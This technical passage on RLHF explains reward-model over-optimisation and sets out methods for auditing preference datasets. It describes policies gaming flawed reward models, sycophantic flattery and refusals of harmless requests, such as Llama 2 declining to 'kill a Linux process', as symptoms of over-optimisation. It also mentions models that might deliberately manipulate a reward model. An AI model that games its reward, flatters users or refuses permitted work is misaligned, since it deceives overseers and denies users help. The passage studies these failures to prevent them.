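Here $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given request. The gain stops growing once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, so the permitted divergence should rise with $\log M$. In best-of-$n$, a developer with twice as many comparisons can therefore choose from about twice as many responses.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-$n$, for $n$ up to 8,192. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. The theory predicts very slow growth, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and doubling the data again would raise it by less than 3%.

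The pattern also held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, but the fit was slightly looser, at 95% to 96%. With the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. The Bradley-Terry formula set the chance of each flip, so flips were most common between responses of similar quality. Random noise is a much milder test than a bias that judges share, and even with random noise, the theory's guaranteed gain depends on how noisy the labels are.

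The experiment is weaker evidence about coverage than its range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons suggests. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data by increasing the number of instructions from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Comparisons and instructions therefore increased together, so the results can't show which of them produced the gain. Spreading 300,000 comparisons over 100,000 instructions might work much better, or it might leave too few comparisons for each instruction.

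The 128 test instructions came from the same public collection as the training instructions, and about a third of each set concerned coding. One model wrote all the responses in both sets. Coverage of both coding and other requests was therefore good from the start, so the test can't show what happens when a kind of request is missing from the training data. According to the theory, dividing $p$ by 100 has the same effect as dividing $M$ by 100. If no compared response is relevant to a request, $p$ is zero and no gain is possible, however large the dataset.

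### What the brakes can do about a gap

The KL penalty is the most common way to limit optimisation, and Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping early. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also applies equally to requests with thousands of comparisons and requests with none. Developers usually monitor the average divergence over instructions, but an average of 5 could include 1% of instructions with a divergence of 100.

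Early stopping needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. As Lambert describes it, the policy's gains on one reward model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This check detects errors that come from the particular pairs in one half, but not a gap in the whole dataset, because both reward models have the same gap.

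DPO has no separate reward model to monitor, but it can also over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two similar methods. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the permitted KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data. A correction for length did not prevent the decline. Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in predicting the preferences had a clear relationship with summary quality, so they gave almost no warning. Developers who use DPO therefore need to save several versions of the policy during training and compare their responses.

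A reward-model ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same data, for example with different random seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using an ensemble helps reduce overoptimisation. Suppose four models give an ordinary pancake recipe scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and give one without flour −1.0, 0.2, 1.9 and 3.0. A developer who used only the last model would train the policy to leave out the flour. Using the lowest of the four scores instead strongly favours the ordinary recipe. This protects against a scoring error only if the models don't all make it. If longer responses usually win in the data, all four models may learn to overrate length, and their agreement will make the inflated scores look reliable.

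Bounded rewards limit how much the policy can gain from one mistake by the reward model. Suppose the reference model writes a strange response once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes it 69% of the time. Capping the advantage at 3 points lowers this to 0.2%. But the cap also limits a rare response that really is excellent, and it gives almost no protection when $\beta = 0.1$. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need to combine limits on how far the policy moves with changes to the reward, because neither is enough alone.

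All these methods limit the damage from a gap, but only new judgements can fill it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by supposing that a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Adding up the gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds should then add the same amount of improvement, but this can't continue indefinitely. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later simulation, found that the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and that over-optimisation shrank but never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Fresh labels also help only with the requests that developers include, so if every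 round uses only recipes and travel plans, the data will still contain no letters of condolence.

### What over-optimisation looks like in use

Lambert lists common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, including stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging, flattery, constant apologies and refusals of harmless requests. In more severe cases, a model switches language mid-answer, fills its output with special characters, or gives mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy's internal activations differed clearly between over-optimised and normal responses, which might provide an early warning.

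None of these signs proves that a developer optimised too far. When Llama 2's chat model was asked how to kill a Linux process, it refused to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals partly to system prompts and to the guidelines behind the training data. If the judges preferred refusals, the reward model captured their preferences accurately, and stopping training earlier would have reduced the problem but not removed it. Having the judges compare versions from different points in training can help distinguish this cause from over-optimisation. If they prefer an earlier version to the final one, over-optimisation is more likely.

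### Loss of variety

Optimisation can also make responses too similar, even when every score is right. Suppose a model gives two replies to a grieving user equally often, one religious and one secular, and the secular reply scores 0.1 higher because slightly more judges preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the RLHF objective favours the secular reply by 2.7 to 1. Best-of-16 favours it much more strongly because it uses only the order of the scores. Beirami and colleagues show that when a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-$n$ returns the lower-scoring one only if all $n$ samples produce it. For best-of-16, the chance of that is one in 65,536. Real replies vary in wording and their scores overlap, so the loss of variety is usually less severe.

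The KL penalty does little to prevent this. It is large when the policy often writes something that the reference model almost never would, but small when the policy drops something that the reference model often writes. Dropping the religious reply entirely raises the divergence by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is well under the 1.84 allowed by best-of-16. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that a model still offers the range of answers its users want. A developer can check this by sampling many responses to the same request and counting the kinds that remain.

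### From a gold model to people

People can disagree with the gold model as well as with the proxy. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses, according to the proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score was much lower. The best of 30,000 described a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, though most people would presumably disagree.

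The experiments also leave out any difference between what judges choose and what they would want on reflection. If judges reward confident mistakes, a gold model trained on their choices will give the policy higher scores as it makes more of those mistakes. The experiments understate the problem in this respect, and may also do so because the proxy and gold models were both built from GPT-3 and probably share some errors. On the other hand, researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the complexity of human preferences, and a developer who uses a large reward model may get better results than these proxies gave. Gao and colleagues add that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

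The rise and fall has also appeared in more realistic settings. Rafailov and colleagues found it in models that learned from human comparisons, although GPT-4 judged the results. The ByteDance team's test scores also peaked and then declined. It is therefore reasonable to expect a peak in ordinary RLHF, but not to rely on a published formula to predict where it will occur.

To locate the peak, developers can have people compare responses from successive versions of the policy. With about 400 comparisons, a 55% win rate is two standard errors above 50%. Smaller differences take many more comparisons to detect, but they matter less near the peak, where the curve is nearly flat. Rare or dangerous requests need their own comparisons, because quality on them can start to fall while the average over all requests is still rising.

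## Checking a preference dataset

A developer who has bought or downloaded a preference dataset has to decide whether to train on it. The number of pairs and a reward model's average accuracy are poor guides, because a dataset can do well on both and still lack requests that users will make. A more useful check has five steps, roughly in order of cost:

1. Tabulate the instructions by kind and the responses by source.
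2. Compare the table with the requests expected in use.
3. Test the labels, partly by having people judge a sample of the pairs again.
4. Train a reward model and measure its accuracy separately for each kind of request.
5. Leave some kinds of request out of training, then test the trained policy on them.

The first two steps need no training, and sometimes they are enough to reject a dataset.

### Tabulating the data

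A language model can do most of the sorting. *When Data is the Algorithm* annotated five open DPO datasets with Magpie, a framework that prompts language models to label instructions. Llama 3.3 70B assigned each instruction to one of 12 kinds and rated its difficulty and quality. The table gives the shares of eight kinds in four of the datasets; the fifth contains only code. The ORPO dataset combines about 44,000 pairs from open sources.

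| Kind | Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Brainstorming | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

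The last row is a concern for anyone building a writing assistant. Rewriting made up 6.6% of the requests from InstructGPT's customers, and a writing assistant would receive a far larger share. The number of editing pairs matters as well as their share. HelpSteer has the largest share but only about 300 pairs, compared with about 4,400 in Tülu 3's data.

These 12 kinds describe what the user wants done, so the table would not show the lack of tool use that Anthropic found in Claude 4's chat data. A developer should also record the language, the number of turns, the system prompt and any tools. The Magpie annotations included language. Most of the datasets are 96–99% English, while about 12% of Tülu 3's data is in other languages, mainly French and German.

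The developer should count how often each source supplies the chosen response and how often it supplies the rejected one. If the counts are lopsided, the reward model may learn to score responses by their source instead of their quality. The developer should also count how many responses come from the policy's starting model or one close to it.

Duplicates need checking at this stage too. Tülu 3's data overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on one and tested on the other will be tested partly on instructions from its training data. All the pairs for one instruction should go into the same set, whether training or test.

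### What a sample of the data can achieve

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin propose three measurements for comparing whole datasets. (This is a different team from the Shen and colleagues at ByteDance.) They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

The first test measured how much accuracy the full dataset adds over a random sample of 10–25% of it. On HH-RLHF, a sample of that size was enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reaching 95% took at least half the pairs, and each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, the largest gain of the four datasets. On every dataset, larger reward models gained less from extra data.

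If a reward model trained on the full dataset does only slightly better than one trained on 10–25% of it, buying more of the same data would probably be a waste. But the remaining 75–90% may still be needed for rare kinds of request. A kind with 200 pairs in the full dataset would have about 20 in a 10% sample, and the reward model could fail on it with little change in the average score.

On RewardBench, the public test for reward models, training on more data often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best chat results at every sample size. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety results, with 10,000 of its pairs apparently beating 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

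A smaller dataset can be more useful than a larger one if more of its pairs are relevant. If 1% of a 140,000-pair dataset concerns the requests that matter, it has 1,400 relevant pairs. A dataset of 10,000 relevant pairs has about seven times as many, and if error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, its error is about 2.7 times smaller. The larger dataset's other 138,600 pairs can also do harm if they teach the model the opposite behavior, as helpfulness comparisons did on dangerous requests in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

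This can't fully explain the result for HH-RLHF, which has tens of thousands of harmlessness comparisons of its own. Those pairs may have less reliable labels, or may resemble RewardBench's safety questions less closely. HH-RLHF also gave the best results on reasoning, although its conversations contain little mathematics or code. A matching subject is therefore a reason to test a dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that the dataset will work.

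### Flipped labels

For their second measurement, Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of the training labels. The table shows how much of its highest accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels reversed.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
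| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, which understates the effect of wrong labels. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, which is already 71% of the maximum if a reward model's highest accuracy is 70%. The 78.9% in the table would then mean an accuracy of 55%, so the model would have lost most of its advantage over guessing. The figures around 95% would mean an accuracy of about 67%, a much smaller loss.

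Randomly flipping some preference labels can leave a reward model's accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The flips shrink the gap between the scores without reversing it, so a policy trained with the same $\beta$ will favour the better response less strongly.

Shen and colleagues found the same shrinkage in their reward models, whose predictions moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. They also measured calibration error, the average difference between the confidence of a model's predictions and how often they are right. For UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of labels. This drop doesn't mean the data improved, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error but is useless for choosing a response.

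A dataset can also be biased even if a reward model trained on it tolerates random label flips. For example, if judges always choose the longer response, a reward model trained on their labels learns to count words and gets 100% on held-out pairs from the same judges. If a developer randomly flips 30% of the training labels, the model still gets 100%, because the rule is simple and the longer response still wins 70% of the time. To find the bias, the developer would need labels from judges who don't share it, or pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better.

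The third measurement is how similar the two responses in each pair are. Shen and colleagues converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Compared with training on random samples of the same size, training on pairs with a cosine below 0.8 often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. A developer can use this measurement to find accidental copies, but it is not a good reason to reject a dataset, since pairs with similar wording can still be useful.

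### When a reward model disagrees with the label

*When Data is the Algorithm* also checked individual labels by scoring both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. In the four general datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code dataset, perhaps because its rejected responses contain deliberately inserted bugs.

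Removing the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with the label improved all five datasets. Llama and Qwen models trained on the filtered data scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on average over 14 benchmarks. Selecting pairs by the size of the score gap worked less well. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered the average scores, while keeping the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label raised them slightly.

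They combined this filter with others to build their own mixture, UltraMix. They kept instructions rated good or excellent, removed duplicates and very easy instructions, and dropped pairs whose chosen response scored low compared with others in its dataset. This first version had 170,000 pairs and did worse than Tülu 3's data on programming and on following constraints. The filters had reduced information seeking from 38% to 31% of the data and reasoning from 9% to 6%. Another table in the paper gives different shares but also shows both falling. They then added back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning.

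| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3, without pairs on which FsfairX disagreed | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| New mixture, filtered only by FsfairX's agreement | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| New mixture, filtered only by instruction quality | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |

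The final version has 30% fewer pairs than Tülu 3's data and outperformed it on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. About 81% of its pairs come from Tülu 3, so building it mostly meant deciding what to remove, and no single filter was enough for that. In the first version, a filter meant to improve labels damaged instruction coverage, so a developer should tabulate the data again after every filter.

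The paper also reports that chosen responses score higher when the instructions are better written, and takes this as evidence that poor instructions lead to poor alignment. The claim is plausible, since a vague request gives judges little basis for a choice, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A reward model's scores for different instructions aren't directly comparable. The rejected responses also scored higher on better instructions, as would happen if only the model's baseline score varied between instructions. Removing pairs with low scores relies on the same comparison, so it may have removed whole kinds of request for no good reason.

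Removing every pair where a single reward model disagrees with the label can also discard many correct labels. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the reward model is right on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of all pairs, with the label wrong on 8% and the reward model wrong on 18%. Removing that 26% raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 97%, so training may well improve. But more than two thirds of the removed labels were right, and those pairs could have helped a new reward model avoid the old one's mistakes.

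FsfairX is not independent of the data either, because its training included UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The researchers compared it with a second reward model on two datasets and found similar distributions of score gaps. This doesn't show that the two models disagree with the same labels, because each could disagree with a quarter of them without any overlap.

A developer can use a reward model to find suspicious pairs, but people should judge a sample of them without seeing the original label. Judging a hundred pairs on which the label and the reward model disagree will show which is usually right. A hundred on which they agree are also worth judging, since both may be biased toward long or flattering responses. The estimates of label noise in public datasets need the same human check.

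### Accuracy by kind of request

Suppose a reward model gets 80% accuracy on kinds of request that make up 95% of the test data, and 50% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.785.$$

The reward model does no better than chance on one request in twenty, but its average accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, a difference that sampling error alone could produce on a test of 1,000 pairs. If those requests concern medicines, the developer has accepted a model that can't tell good medical advice from bad.

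The remedy is a separate score for each kind, with enough pairs behind it. If a reward model gets 30 of 50 pairs right, its measured accuracy is $\hat p = 0.6$. With $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.638 \pm 0.141}{1.077},$$

or about 46% to 72%. The reward model might be guessing or might be fairly good. About 100 pairs are needed before a score of 60% rules out guessing. Fifty are enough for a cruder purpose, since a score of 80% on 50 pairs has an interval of 67% to 89%.

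A developer who tests 20 kinds of pairs should expect about one to fall outside its interval by chance, so the kinds with the worst results need a second test on new pairs. The test labels must also be more accurate than the training labels. If the same hurried judges produced both, a reward model can score well by learning their mistakes. Replacing the instruction in a pair with a similar one that has a different right answer will show whether the reward model uses the instruction at all.

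Developers who plan to use DPO can train a reward model just for this check. It will show whether the data contains a usable signal, but the DPO policy may not learn the same thing from the data.

### What reward-model benchmarks show

Most benchmarks pair a good response with a worse one and treat the first as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can change their ranking when the user wants something different. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that varied in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, and then a request to suit each response. In one task about the term "armed robbery", the short, formal response suits a user who wants a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a user explaining the term to teenagers at a community workshop.

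The best of 24 reward-model configurations chose the right response in 70.0% of pairs. Picking the right response out of four was much harder. The highest score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The reward model with the best pairwise score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached about 73% on chat and safety but only 66% on reasoning. When Zhou and Li reworded a request without changing its meaning, this model ranked all four responses in the same order across three wordings only 58% of the time.

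These results suggest that a high score on an ordinary benchmark can come partly from knowing what people usually like. They don't show how often the problem arises in real use, because language models wrote both the requests and the responses. People checked only a fifth of the tasks, and the differences are all in style.

A benchmark score may not predict the trained policy's quality. Zhou and Li did not train any policies, and they cite Ivison and colleagues (2024) for the finding that benchmark gains may not carry over to the policy. Other evidence also suggests that the two are only loosely related. Lin and colleagues got better policies when a more accurate reward model ranked new responses, but Lu and colleagues found that improving the reward model stopped helping after a point.

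A reward model's accuracy is only loosely connected to the quality of the policy trained with it, because accuracy doesn't reflect which mistakes the model makes. Suppose two reward models each rank 90 of 100 pairs of pancake recipes correctly. The first makes its ten mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality. The second makes them on recipes without flour, which it scores far above everything else. Only a policy trained with the second will learn to leave out the flour. A benchmark's fixed responses may not include such a recipe. A benchmark is still useful for rejecting reward models that score poorly, but a high score is not enough reason to accept one.

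### Testing the policy on kinds left out

The last step tests how well the policy handles requests that the data doesn't cover. A developer might remove every medical request from both the preference pairs and the instructions used for optimisation, then train a policy on the rest. People then judge its answers to medical requests against answers from the starting model and from a policy trained on all the data.

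If a policy trained without the medical pairs handles medical requests about as well as one trained on the full dataset, what it learned from other subjects carries over to medicine. If it does no better than the starting model, the dataset needs medical pairs. The most serious result is a policy that does worse than the starting model, because training on other subjects has done harm. The policy may have learned, for example, to refuse harmless questions or to answer confidently where caution was needed.

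The kind of request left out of the dataset should resemble the gap that worries the developer. Leaving out cooking requests, for example, reveals little about how a model will behave with access to an email account. If the dataset already lacks tool use, the developer can test the policy on agentic tasks directly, without removing anything. Training a second policy is expensive, so a developer may run this test on a smaller model, though a larger one may generalise differently. If the developer later trains on the test requests, they will no longer reveal gaps.

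### What to repair first

Repairs should usually start with the instructions, then move to the responses and finally the labels. New instructions need new responses, which in turn need new labels, so money spent on relabelling is wasted if the developer later replaces the pairs. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* divides collection into a similar sequence, starting with collecting prompts, then generating and filtering responses, and ending with human labelling.

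The checks show what to fix first for each kind of request. If the table has few or no pairs of that kind, the developer needs more instructions of that kind. If there are plenty of pairs but the responses are all alike, or unlike anything the policy writes, the developer needs new responses to the same instructions. If the instructions and responses both look adequate but people who judge the pairs again often reject the original labels, the problem is the labels.

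The main exception is a mistake in the judges' guidelines. Every new pair would repeat it, so the developer should correct the guidelines before collecting more pairs. When several kinds of request need work, the developer can prioritize them the same way as for over-sampling, by weighing how common the errors are against how much harm they do.
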